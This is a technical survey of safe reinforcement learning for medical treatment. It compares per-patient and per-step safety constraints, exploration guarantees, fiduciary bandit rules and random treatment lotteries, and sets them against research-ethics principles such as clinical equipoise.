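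Harm to a hospital patient can be irreversible even when each patient is a new episode. A reset lets the learner continue with the next patient, but it doesn't bring back one who died. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists periodic resets among the ways in which theorists assume that every error is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) says that much of the field "assumes away the problem" by studying only ergodic tasks. The same criticism applies to the proof of Xu and colleagues, even though a guarantee for each patient is meant for exactly those settings where errors can't be undone.

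Three ways of dealing with irreversible states would each require a hospital to give something else up. Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only with policies that leave it at least a chosen probability of returning to its starting state whenever someone calls it back. The same return policy has to work in all the models that the agent considers possible, rather than a different one in each. If one of two antidotes works and the doctors don't know which, a way back exists, but they can't rely on it. Finding out whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely, and Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Their method explored simulated Martian terrain while keeping a way back to the start. In sepsis, where some patients die under ordinary treatment, the hospital would have to set the required probability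 quite low.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, for example a doctor, what to do whenever it meets an unfamiliar state. Without help, the agent may face two untried actions, one leading to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, with no way to tell them apart. With help, and if knowledge carries over between similar states, the agent comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor in a single lifetime without resets, and it asks less and less often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also leaves exploration to a mentor. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues measures regret against the mentor, so it guarantees performance close to the doctor's, but discovering a treatment that no doctor uses would still require trying it on a patient.

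The third way is to abstain, which *Learning When Not to Learn* studies. A program that advises doctors can do this because they can treat the patient without it, but the doctors themselves can't, since leaving a patient untreated is also a treatment decision.

### Simulated sepsis and HIV patients

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated patients with sepsis and with HIV. The sepsis task follows the AI Clinician's model, whose developers grouped the records of intensive-care patients into 750 states and estimated from the same records how patients move between them. Xu and colleagues compared the algorithm with UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm with no safety constraint, and with CUCB-VI, whose constraint applies only to a running total. They ran each algorithm at least four times.

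The HIV task has continuous measurements instead of a list of states, so the agent can't count how often it has tried each dose in each state. Xu and colleagues instead use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. They call this version purely empirical, meaning that their theorem doesn't cover it, and they ran it at least nine times.

The algorithm broke the constraint less often than the methods it was compared with, but it still broke it sometimes. Most of the differences in return were within the margin of error, so the constraint may not have reduced return at all, or may have reduced it moderately but by too little to be detected in so few runs.

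A handful of runs is also weak evidence about a guarantee that should hold with a probability such as 95%. If the guarantee had a 50% chance of failing in each run, four runs would still pass without a failure about 6% of the time, and with a 25% chance, nine runs would do so about 8% of the time. The experiments show that the override reduces harmful exploration, but they can't establish a failure rate of 5%. The violations that did occur suggest caution about applying the theorem to tasks that don't meet its assumptions.

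The choice of baselines also matters, because neither UCBVI nor CUCB-VI is designed to limit the loss within an episode. An algorithm that is should do better on that measure. StepMix would have been a harder test, but Li and colleagues published it a few months after the final version of Xu and colleagues' paper. Li and colleagues didn't include the per-step algorithm in their own experiments either.

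The sepsis simulator is least reliable for rarely used treatments, which are the ones an exploring agent seeks out. This weakness affects all the algorithms tested on it. Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by generating 2.5 million virtual courses of treatment under the doctors' usual policy. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and the average length was 14.5 steps, against 14.4. This close match applies only to ordinary care. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors chose the treatment that the AI Clinician ranks best in no more than 5% of their decisions, so the model is based on few observations of that treatment in those states. Komorowski and colleagues say that their system is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

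### Little direct following

Later research has mostly taken other approaches. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) keeps the cumulative constraint and a known, fixed baseline. Li and colleagues apply the constraint to single episodes instead, but they don't cite the per-step proposal.

In *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, Cai, Zhang and Wang also separate a learner that seeks reward freely from a "guardian" that corrects its actions before they take effect. However, the guardian enforces rules and does not track how much an episode has lost so far. Apparently no later work has built on the reward deficit, the changing baseline or the shared exploratory runs, or criticized them in detail, so almost everything known about how they work in practice comes from the original paper.

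### What "every patient" means

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues say that the algorithm ensures good performance compared with the baseline "for every patient". The 2021 preprint called the constraint a safety property. The published version calls it a constraint on exploration, which is more accurate because the constraint, like any limit on expected results, restricts the hospital's decisions and not their outcomes. The paper at one point treats a violation as an "adverse outcome", but a patient can die when the deficit is zero or recover after a reckless dose.

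Suppose the value is the chance of survival, the baseline has the 22.5% mortality of ordinary care, and $\eta$ is 0.05. Every patient's chance of survival on admission is then at least 72.5%. Among 1,000 patients, the hospital should expect 225 deaths under the baseline and at most 275 while it learns. The constraint allows these 50 additional deaths, but it prevents the hospital from choosing 50 people and taking away their whole chance of survival, which a cumulative guarantee with the same total loss would allow.

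Even this protection is weak for the sickest patients, because the budget is the same however low a patient's chance of survival is. A budget of 0.05 allows the hospital to reduce a patient's chance of survival from 90% to 85%, but it also allows a reduction to zero for a patient who has deteriorated until the baseline offers only a 5% chance.

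## The case for a fixed safety limit at every step

Some harms have a limit that doesn't depend on how well the usual treatment works. A drug has a maximum dose and a road has a speed limit, whatever the existing policy does. The learner must then satisfy

$$c_h(s_{k,h},a_{k,h}) \le \tau \quad \text{for every episode } k \text{ and every step } h,$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of an action at step $h$, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, give the example of a power grid, where operators must avoid a blackout at every moment.

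Suppose the per-step limit is $\tau = 0.5$ and a patient's four doses have costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.3, which would satisfy a limit of 0.5 on the average cost per step. But the fourth dose exceeds the per-step limit by 0.4, and the three milder doses don't offset that. A per-step limit can also allow a higher total cost. Four doses with a cost of 0.5 each all meet the limit, but they add up to 2, while the first course adds up to only 1.2. If the harm accumulates, as it does with radiation, the hospital also needs a limit on the total.

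Doctors can enforce a maximum dose by excluding higher doses. A limit is harder to enforce when it applies to an unknown effect, such as how far a new combination of drugs will lower a patient's blood pressure. The learner must then keep that effect within the limit while still estimating it.

### Small changes to a known safe action

Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, study episodes with a single choice. An action is a list of numbers, such as the doses of two drugs, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The learner knows a baseline action and its expected reward $r_b$, and every action it takes must have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)r_b$. This sets a minimum reward instead of a maximum cost, but it also applies to each patient separately.

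To learn about other doses as well, the algorithm blends the baseline action $x_b$ with a little randomness:

$$x = (1-\rho)\,x_b + \rho\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a random vector of length 1 that averages to zero. If the vector of unknown weights has length at most $S$, the random part can lower the expected reward by no more than $\rho S$. The blend is therefore safe as long as

$$(1-\rho)\,r_b - \rho S \ge (1-\alpha)\,r_b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho \le \frac{\alpha r_b}{S + r_b}.$$

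In one of the paper's simulations the baseline is worth 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $S$ is 1, so the floor is 0.4 and $\rho$ can be at most 1/15. At $\rho = 1/15$, the worst possible blend is worth $\tfrac{14}{15} \times 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{15} = 0.4$.

As results come in, the algorithm calculates which actions would meet the floor under every set of weights that still fits the data. Once its data cover all directions well enough, it chooses freely among those actions. In the simulation, the early blends were worth around 0.475, and no action fell below the floor in the first 3,000 rounds. Moradipari and colleagues prove that the number of rounds spent on blends grows at most with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, whereas the bound for an earlier algorithm grew with the square root. However, the new bound has $\alpha^4$ in its denominator, so halving the permitted loss can multiply it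 by 16.

A hospital using this method would give every early patient a slightly altered dose, without first treating nine patients as usual to build up a budget. No patient would get a worthless treatment. But the method only works for actions that can be altered slightly, so it couldn't be used to decide whether to operate.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* applies the same blend to several related tasks at once, such as treating similar patients at several hospitals. If the weights in all the tasks are combinations of a few shared patterns, data from each task help with the others. The bound on total regret then grows with the square root of the number of tasks, rather than in proportion to it, as it would if each task were learned separately. Because the random vectors are Gaussian, they have no maximum length, so the blends are safe only with high probability.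 The proof also assumes that the actions are Gaussian, which no longer holds once the learner starts choosing them deliberately.

With a floor on reward, the best action always meets the limit. With a separate limit on cost, the best permitted action may lie close to the limit, where it is hardest to show that it is safe. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study this case and mention a drug that relieves a symptom but may have too many side effects. Their learner starts from a known safe action with cost $c_0$ and reward $r_0$, and their bound on regret contains the ratio

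$$\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}.$$

If the safe drug has a reward of 0.6 and the limit is 0.5, the ratio is 1 when the drug's cost is 0.1 and 4 when its cost is 0.4. As with limits on a whole episode, a safe action with a cost near the limit leaves little room to try untested actions.

### When a harmless action leads to a dead end

In longer episodes, an action may be harmless now but lead to a state where no safe action remains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) rules this out by assuming that every state has a known safe action, so the learner can check each step separately. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption, so their learner has to look ahead for such states.

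Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, define the safe choices by working backwards from the end of the episode. They count every state after the last step as safe. For each earlier step,

$$\mathcal{A}^{\text{safe}}_h(s) = \left\{ a : c_h(s,a) \le \tau \ \text{ and every possible next state is in } \mathcal{V}^{\text{safe}}_{h+1} \right\},$$

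and $\mathcal{V}^{\text{safe}}_h$ contains the states that have at least one such action. The safe states and actions together, with the transitions between them, form the safe subgraph. Here is an example with three steps and a limit of 0.5, worked out from the bottom row upwards:

| Step | State | Action | Cost | Next state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted | Drug A | 0.3 | Stable | Yes |
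| 1 | Admitted | Drug B | 0.1 | Stable (95%) or tolerant (5%) | No, it may lead to the tolerant state |
| 2 | Stable | Usual dose | 0.1 | Stable | Yes |
| 2 | Tolerant | Usual dose | 0.2 | Resistant | No, it leads to the resistant state |
| 2 | Tolerant | High dose | 0.7 | Stable | No, it costs too much |
| 3 | Stable | Usual dose | 0.1 | End | Yes |
| 3 | Resistant | Usual dose | 0.8 | End | No, it costs too much |
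| 3 | Resistant | High dose | 0.9 | End | No, it costs too much |

Drug B looks better than drug A on the first day, but only drug A belongs to the safe subgraph. Drug B would be just as unsafe if one patient in a million, rather than 5%, became tolerant.

This makes the rule very strict in medicine. If every treatment carries some small risk of leading to a state without safe options, then no treatment is safe and the limit is impossible to meet. Shi and colleagues point out that the same happens in any task where every other state can lead to an unsafe one. Xu and colleagues measure losses against a learned baseline, and their proof requires every state to be reachable from every other. A fixed limit requires the dangerous states to be avoidable, so a task with even one dangerous state can't satisfy both assumptions.

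### Learning without breaking the limit

Like the per-episode methods, a method that never breaks the limit needs a safe starting point. Amani and colleagues assume that the learner knows one safe action in each state and its cost. They also assume that costs are a weighted sum of known features, so the learner can infer the costs of actions it has not tried. Suppose the cost of a drug is proportional to its dose, and the learner knows that 2 units cost 0.2. It can infer that 3 units cost 0.3, and if it adds a second drug, it only has to estimate that drug's cost. If the estimate is 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.1, the combination costs at most 0.45, and the learner may use it if the limit is at least that high. The learner picks the permitted action with the highest optimistic value.

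If the safe action's cost $c_0$ is unknown, the learner can estimate it by repeating the action. Amani and colleagues calculate that this takes at least $16 \log K/(\tau-c_0)^2$ repetitions in each state and at each step. With 10,000 planned episodes, that is about 920 repetitions if the cost is 0.4 below the limit. If the cost is only 0.1 below the limit, the number rises to about 14,700, which exceeds the number of planned episodes.

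The algorithm of Shi and colleagues, LSVI-NEW, starts from a known safe subgraph, for example a course of treatment that never leads to a dead end. It stays inside this subgraph for an initial period. After that, it repeats five steps in every episode:

1. It estimates the cost of each possible transition from noisy observations and adds a margin for error.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it permits an action only if all its possible transitions stay below the limit with the margin included, and all its possible next states still have a permitted action.
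3. It updates its estimate of what the next states are worth.
4. It calculates an optimistic value for each permitted action. This includes extra bonuses for actions whose costs are uncertain, or whose costs are uncertain at other steps of the episode.
5. It takes the permitted action with the highest value.

The extra bonuses in the fourth step address a problem that look-ahead creates. In the table above, the hospital may already know that drug A has a cost of 0.3, but it can't use the drug until it has shown that stable patients have a safe dose on the second and third days. Uncertainty about the third day therefore blocks a good choice on the first, and the bonuses reward the learner for reducing that uncertainty.

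LSVI-NEW also needs a complete list of the states to which each action can lead, although it doesn't need their probabilities. Shi and colleagues explain that if the list for an action wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner never tries that action, which may be the best one, and that if the list omits an unsafe state that does occur, the learner will eventually end up there. Doctors may have such a list for an old drug, but one purpose of a trial of a new drug is to find out what can happen.

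Given this knowledge and some assumptions about how smoothly rewards and transitions vary, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no step of any episode breaks the limit. The algorithm must be given the starting subgraph and the list of transitions, so the first patient's safety depends entirely on what the doctors already knew.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) use an emergency stop instead of look-ahead. Their agent takes only actions whose estimated cost plus a margin is below the limit. If it reaches a state with no such action, it stops before breaking the limit and returns to the start. It then penalises the action that led there. The penalty is a constant divided by the margin, so it grows as the cost estimates become more precise and the margin shrinks. If the constant is 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2, and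 a margin of 0.05 gives 20. Early stops are often unnecessary, so it makes sense to penalise them lightly.

The method stayed within its safety limits in simulated tasks, even during training. Wachi and colleagues give the example of Mars rovers, for which safety on average isn't enough because a single failure can end the mission. But a rover on Mars is hard to rescue, and they concede that stopping may be too expensive in hazardous places. In a hospital, a doctor can take over from the program, but nobody can return a patient who has developed tolerance to a drug to the state in which they were admitted.

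### How the safe region grows and where it stops

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask how far a learner can get if it may never take a risk. They consider machines whose next state is fully determined by the current state and action. The learner begins with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each action. A feasible zone is a set of states and actions in which every state respects the limit and which the machine can't leave, whichever of the possible next states occurs.

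Safe equilibrium exploration alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone completely. It uses the results to narrow down what could happen just outside the zone, which works only if similar actions in similar states have similar results. Specifically, if two state–action pairs are a distance of 1 apart, their next states must be at most a constant $L$ apart.

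Suppose the learner has seen one action lead to position 10, and everything above 13 is unsafe. Under the rough model, a neighbouring action at distance 1 could lead anywhere from 5 to 15. If $L$ is 2, the neighbouring action must lead to a position between 8 and 12, so the learner can try it if it also knows how to stay safe from each of those positions. If $L$ is 4, the range is 6 to 14 and the action stays forbidden.

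Yang and colleagues tested this on a point that the learner pushes along a line and on a pendulum. The theory covers continuous movement, but the algorithm has to divide it into a grid. In each test the learner already knew exactly how the machine behaves in a small area around its resting state:

| Task | Radius of known states | Radius of known actions | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
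| Moving point | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |
| | 1 | 1 | 0.44% |
| | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 2.55% |
| | 3 | 1 | 4.55% |
| | 3 | 2 | 52.05% |
| | 4 | 2 | 62.71% |

The results change abruptly with the size of the starting area. Below a certain size, exploration stops almost immediately, because the learner can't prove that any neighbouring action is safe. A slightly larger area allows a first expansion, which provides the data for the next one. The results also change abruptly with the estimate of $L$. For the moving point, the true value is 1.73. The learner found the whole zone with an estimate of 1.90, but only 1.08% of it with an estimate of 2.00. An estimate below the true value is worse, because the learner might rule out something that can happen. The learner never broke the limit in these tests.

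Even with a perfect model, a learner that must stay safe at every step can't leave its starting region if unsafe states surround it. Suppose a motor runs smoothly below 40 revolutions per second and above 60, but vibrates dangerously in between, and the learner can change its speed only gradually. A learner that starts at 20 will explore every speed up to 40 and stop there. Yang and colleagues note that exploration will probably cover only the part of the safe zone connected to its starting point, and that reaching another part requires a new start inside it. A limit on the total cost could allow an engineer to run the motor quickly through the dangerous speeds, but a limit at every step forbids this.

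Regret doesn't include this loss, because Shi and colleagues compare their learner with the best policy that respects the limit from the same starting state, and that policy can't cross the dangerous range either. The motor could have zero regret at 40 revolutions even if 70 were equally safe and much better. Regret does include the loss when a region is connected to the start but the learner can't prove it safe. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues also adopt an assumption from Amani and colleagues that there are intermediate steps between the known safe action and any other action. This is realistic for doses but not for a choice between a drug and an operation.

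### Starting with no known safe action

Other researchers accept that the learner will break the limit at first and try to keep the sum of the excesses small:

$$\text{Violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left[ c_h(s_{k,h},a_{k,h}) - \tau \right]_+ .$$

This measure is strong violation counted at each step instead of over each episode, using the action the patient actually receives. The four doses with costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 add 0.4 to it.

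Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume that every state has a safe action but that the learner doesn't know which one it is. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, is optimistic about both rewards and costs, and picks the action that maximises

$$Q_h(s,a) - Z_h\left[\,\hat c_h(s,a) - \tau\,\right]_+ ,$$

where $\hat c$ is the optimistic estimate of the cost and $Z_h$ is a penalty that never falls. The penalty starts at 1 and, after each episode, is at least as large as the number of episodes so far. At the start, an action with an estimated excess of 0.4 loses 0.4 from its score, so the learner takes it if it promises 0.5 more reward. After 1,000 episodes, an estimated excess of just 0.01 costs at least 10, twice as much as an episode of five steps can earn.

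Wei and colleagues recommend this aggressive start because taking risks early makes most later episodes safer. They prove that the violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, and that no algorithm without prior knowledge can improve on that rate in general.

Zuo and colleagues need even less at the start. Some states may have no safe action, as long as a safe policy exists from the initial state. Shi and colleagues treat an action as unsafe until the data show that it is safe, whereas Zuo and colleagues do the opposite. Their algorithm, SVAE, works as follows in each episode:

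1. It takes the average observed cost of each action and subtracts a margin, which gives the lowest plausible cost.
2. Working backwards, it keeps an action as a candidate if its lowest plausible cost is within the limit and all the next states seen so far still have candidates.
3. It calculates optimistic values for the candidates, with larger bonuses where rewards or later prospects have varied more.
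4. It takes the candidate with the highest value. If a state has no candidates left, it takes the action with the highest value of all.
5. It records the reward, the cost and the next state.

The last part of the fourth step is questionable in medicine. When a patient has reached a dead end, the algorithm does not search for the least harmful action. In the resistant state, it would give the high dose, with a cost of 0.9, if that dose had a slightly higher optimistic value than the usual one. The theorem still holds because the learner gradually stops leading patients into such states.

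With high probability, the total violation is at most of the order of

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. For the StepMix task with five states, five actions and three steps, this comes to $1{,}500 + 1{,}125 = 2{,}625$ over 10,000 episodes. If every action that costs too much exceeds the limit by at least $\Delta$, another bound applies:

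$$\frac{SAH}{\Delta} + S^2AH^2.$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$, this gives 1,875, and apart from logarithms it doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

$\Delta$ appears in the denominator because a small excess takes longer to detect. In the same task, with a failure probability of 5%, SVAE takes about 270 trials to rule out a dose with a cost of 0.9, and each trial exceeds the limit by 0.4. It takes about 4,300 trials to rule out a dose with a cost of 0.6, which exceeds the limit by only 0.1. The milder dose does less harm to each patient but adds four times as much to the total violation, 432 compared with 108.

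Dead ends take longer still to detect, because the learner has to discover both that an action leads to one and that every action there is unsafe. For an action that itself breaks the limit, Zuo and colleagues measure the difficulty as 1 divided by the square of the amount by which it exceeds the limit. For an action that leads to a dead end, they add up the difficulties of all the actions available in that state and divide by the chance of reaching it. In the table with drugs A and B, the resistant state has a difficulty of about 17, the tolerant state about 42, and drug B about $42/0.05$, or roughly 850. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the hospital would have to give drug B to about 850 patients before it could rule the drug out. About 42 of them would become tolerant, and each of those would get at least one dose above the limit. Zuo and colleagues prove that no reliable method can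 do substantially better in simple tasks with this kind of branching.

SVAE might also cross the motor's dangerous speeds and discover the good range beyond them. But once it had enough data to recognise the crossing as unsafe, it would have to give up that range.

### Mean costs and actual costs

Most of these limits apply to an action's mean cost, even when the papers call them hard constraints. They therefore permit a dose that severely harms some patients, as long as its mean cost is low enough. Shi and colleagues come closer to limiting actual harm by capping the mean cost of every possible transition. If collapse is a separate state and moving into it has a cost of 1, their rule forbids any dose that can cause a collapse, however rarely.

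| Method | What must stay within the limit | What the learner needs at the start | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moradipari and colleagues | Mean reward of the action | A baseline action | None |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Mean cost of the action | A safe action | None |
| Amani and colleagues | Mean cost of the action | A safe action in every state | None |
| Shi and colleagues | Mean cost of each possible transition | A safe subgraph and a list of possible transitions | None |
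| Wachi and colleagues | Actual cost | An emergency stop | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Actual state | A rough model that includes the truth | None |
| Wei and colleagues | Mean cost of the action | Nothing known to be safe | Bounded in total |
| Zuo and colleagues | Mean cost of the action | Nothing known to be safe | Bounded in total |

"None" here means none with high probability, except that the guarantee of Yang and colleagues is certain if the model and the estimate of $L$ are right. Wachi and colleagues can limit what actually happens because they assume that the state and action determine the cost exactly. Yang and colleagues can do so because they assume that the state and action determine the next state as well. Neither assumption holds for patients, who may react differently to the same dose even in the same recorded state. A hospital can put an absolute limit on each patient's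 dose, but it can usually limit only the mean reaction.

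## Whether a fair lottery protects the individual

A hospital can't control how a patient reacts to a drug, but it can control whether it assigns treatments at random. Several of the methods described so far choose a treatment at random and check only the average over the possible draws. The per-episode limits work this way, and so does the strong violation of Efroni and colleagues. Xu and colleagues instead calculate the reward deficit from the dose the patient actually gets, so an unlucky draw counts in full. The choice between them depends on whether keeping the chance of a bad treatment acceptably low is enough to protect a patient, or whether the treatment the patient gets must itself be acceptable.

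### Guarantees before and after the draw

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, study this choice in a simple model of a recommendation system, such as a navigation app that picks routes for drivers. People arrive one at a time, and the system picks an option for each. Every option has a fixed but unknown value, the same for everybody, so a single trial reveals it. At the start, people know only each option's average value. The default is the option with the highest average, which they would pick without the system.

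A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must use everything they know in the client's interest. A system that did this for each person would always pick the option with the highest expected value so far. Bahar and colleagues call it a delegate, and point out that it rarely learns much. They propose two weaker rules, which compare a person's prospects only with the default. If $h$ is everything the system has learned and $p_i$ is the probability that it picks option $i$, ex-ante individual rationality requires

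$$\sum_i p_i\, \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid h] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_{\text{default}} \mid h],$$

where $X_i$ is the option's value. Ex-post individual rationality requires

$$\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid h] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X_{\text{default}} \mid h] \quad \text{for every option with } p_i > 0.$$

"Ex post" here means after the draw but before the result. Both rules still allow bad luck with the option itself.

In the paper's example, the default, X, is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30. Y is worth between 0 and 20, and Z between 0 and 10. Their averages are 15, 10 and 5, so the first person gets X under every rule. Suppose X turns out to be worth 8. A lottery that gives the next person Y with probability $p$ and Z otherwise meets the ex-ante rule if $10p + 5(1-p) \ge 8$, so $p$ must be at least 0.6. Whoever draws Z gets 5 on average, although X is already known to be worth 8. The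 ex-post rule allows Y and forbids Z.

The lottery works because Y's expected advantage over X offsets Z's disadvantage. That advantage may disappear once somebody has tried Y. If Y turns out to be worth 3, nothing is left to offset Z's disadvantage, and nobody ever tries Z. If Y turns out to be worth 9, the system can still give Z to one person in four, because $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 5 = 8$. If the draw picks Z first, the system can still try Y afterwards, whatever Z was worth. Bahar and colleagues' algorithm therefore works out the best order of trials in advance.

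How much the system may explore depends on what the first person finds:

| Value of X | Chance | Delegate | Ex-post rule | Ex-ante rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 19% | Y, then Z if no known value is above 5 | Y and Z | Y and Z |
| 6–9 | 13% | Y | Y | Y, and Z through a lottery |
| 10 | 3% | Y | Y | Y |
| 11–30 | 65% | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more |

So in about two cases out of three, exploration ends after one person, whichever rule is used. If X is worth 11, nobody will ever try Y, even though Y has a 43% chance of being better.

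The ex-post rule still protects the individual less than a delegate would. If X is worth 4 and Y turns out to be worth 7, a delegate gives everyone Y from then on. The ex-post rule lets the system try Z, because Z's value of 5 is more than X's 4, even though the person who gets Z could have had 7 from Y.

### What the rules cost in lost welfare

Bahar and colleagues prove that even the ex-ante rule can greatly reduce the average result. Suppose the default treatment is worth exactly 1, and each of 99 others has slightly less than a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 0. Each of the 99 is worth just under 1 on average, so any lottery that includes one breaks the rule, and every patient gets the default. A hospital free to explore would try all 99 and have a 63% chance of finding one worth 100. With enough later patients, its average result would be about 63.

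Now suppose that the default has a just over 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, so its average is slightly above 2. The hospital also has a treatment that is certain to be worth 2. The first patient gets the default, which is nearly always worth 1. The ex-ante rule then allows lotteries between the treatment worth 2 and the long shots, while the ex-post rule still forbids every long shot because each is slightly below 1. With these numbers, long-run welfare under the ex-ante rule is more than 20 times that under the ex-post rule, according to the paper's formula. The ex-post rule can in turn yield higher welfare than a delegate by a similar factor.

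These examples are worst cases, in which the promising treatments fall just short of the default. When every option's value is spread evenly over the same range and the default is only slightly better on average, the ex-ante rule loses at most an eighth of the achievable welfare.

The model also understates how many people must bear the risk of exploration in medicine. It assumes that one trial reveals an option's value, so only one person has to take that risk for each untried option. In the first section's example, the optimistic policy gave a worse drug to twelve patients before it stopped using it. Bahar and colleagues leave random results to future work.

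### One draw for a whole course of treatment

Li and colleagues use the same kind of lottery for entire episodes. EpsMix, their variant of StepMix, draws one complete policy on admission, and the patient follows it to the end. If the optimistic policy's guaranteed value reaches the floor, everyone gets that policy. If only the baseline's does, EpsMix picks the optimistic policy with the probability $\rho$ that makes the average of the guaranteed values equal to the floor. With guaranteed values of 10 for the baseline and 4 for the optimistic policy, and a floor of 9,

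$$\rho = \frac{10-9}{10-4} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

One patient in six gets a policy guaranteed only 4, yet the constraint counts as met for every patient because they all faced the same draw. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy a patient draws may fall below the floor. In their simulations, EpsMix learned slightly faster than StepMix.

If the optimistic policy might be worth nothing, $\rho$ falls to one tenth. About ten out of 100 patients then get a policy with no guaranteed value, as many as the guarantee on the running average allowed. So a per-episode guarantee prevents this only if it applies after the draw. A guarantee that applies before the draw changes how the hospital picks the ten patients but doesn't limit how much each of them may lose.

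Drawing the optimistic policy in EpsMix differs somewhat from drawing Z, however. The patient may do better than on the baseline, because the 4 is a lower bound and the optimistic policy is the one that might turn out best, whereas Z's 5 is the system's best estimate. But the draw between Y and Z has its own advantage, because Y is expected to beat the default. In EpsMix, a patient who doesn't draw the optimistic policy gets only the usual treatment.

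### The argument from equal chances

The best case for a lottery is that everyone could accept it for selfish reasons. Before the draw between Y and Z, each person expects at least 8, which is what they would get without the system. Nobody has singled them out, and later people gain. If the second person draws Z, the system learns the values of both Y and Z, and everyone from the fourth person on expects about 11.84, compared with 11.71 under the ex-post rule. Over a thousand people, the difference adds up to about 120. The number of people exposed to lotteries also doesn't grow with the population. In this example, Bahar and colleagues' bounds imply that exploration ends after fewer than 100 people on average.

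Refusing the lottery also harms people. If a better treatment exists and nobody may try it, every later patient gets a worse one. These patients differ from those harmed by the lottery only in that no one can identify them.

A defender can add that doctors already accept treatments that fail some patients at random. Suppose 80% of patients survive with the standard drug. The hospital also has a drug with a 90% survival rate and an untested one with an expected rate of 10% and a small chance of being much better. If a lottery gives seven patients in eight the 90% drug and the eighth the untested one, every patient has an 80% chance of survival before the draw, the same as with the standard drug.

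Nobody can tell in advance whom the standard drug will fail, but after the draw the hospital knows which patient is about to get the untested drug, and it could still give that patient the 90% one. If a blood test could show which patients a drug would kill, doctors would have to use it. Keeping the doctor ignorant of the draw doesn't remove this duty. Freedman's *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) makes a similar argument about researchers who agree not to look at a trial's early results, comparing this to a doctor who doesn't call the laboratory for a patient's test results.

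Lotteries may also depend on keeping the patient ignorant. Bahar and colleagues' second algorithm is for people who can refuse a recommendation. It divides them into blocks, picks one person in each block at random to explore, and gives the others the default or the best option known. Nobody can tell whether they are the explorer, so following the recommendation makes sense on average. A selfish person who knew they had drawn Z would choose the default instead. Bahar and colleagues criticise earlier systems for betraying people's trust by recommending options the system has reason to think are worse than the default, but a recommendation of Z is open to the same criticism.

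### What research ethics requires of a random draw

Doctors assign treatments at random in clinical trials, but only when the treatments meet conditions set by research ethics, so these trials don't by themselves show that any lottery is acceptable.

The World Medical Association (1964) adopted the Declaration of Helsinki as a statement of principles for medical research on people, and last revised it in 2024. The current version accepts that the main purpose of such research is to produce knowledge, but states that this purpose "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants". The benefit to later patients therefore can't justify a lottery on its own. The quoted wording doesn't specify whether a patient's interests lie in a fair draw or in the treatment that results from it. However, the Declaration also makes doctors who do research responsible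 for protecting participants' life and health. This duty is a better fit for a guarantee that holds after the draw, because the result is already available when the doctor gives the treatment.

Freedman's condition is equipoise, a state of genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. The strict version, which Freedman calls theoretical equipoise, requires the evidence for both treatments to balance exactly, so a single extra recovery would end the trial. Freedman instead proposes clinical equipoise, which exists as long as expert clinicians disagree, or soon would, about which treatment is preferable. An individual doctor may strongly prefer one treatment but must recognise that competent colleagues prefer the other. The trial must also have a reasonable prospect of settling the dispute.

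A delegate behaves like a doctor who insists on theoretical equipoise, because any difference in expected value decides its choice. In the first section's example, only four patients have had the new drug, and a delegate that goes by the observed recovery rates gives everyone the standard drug. Results from four patients would convince few experts, so clinical equipoise could still hold and a trial could go ahead. Freedman's condition therefore allows much more learning than a delegate does.

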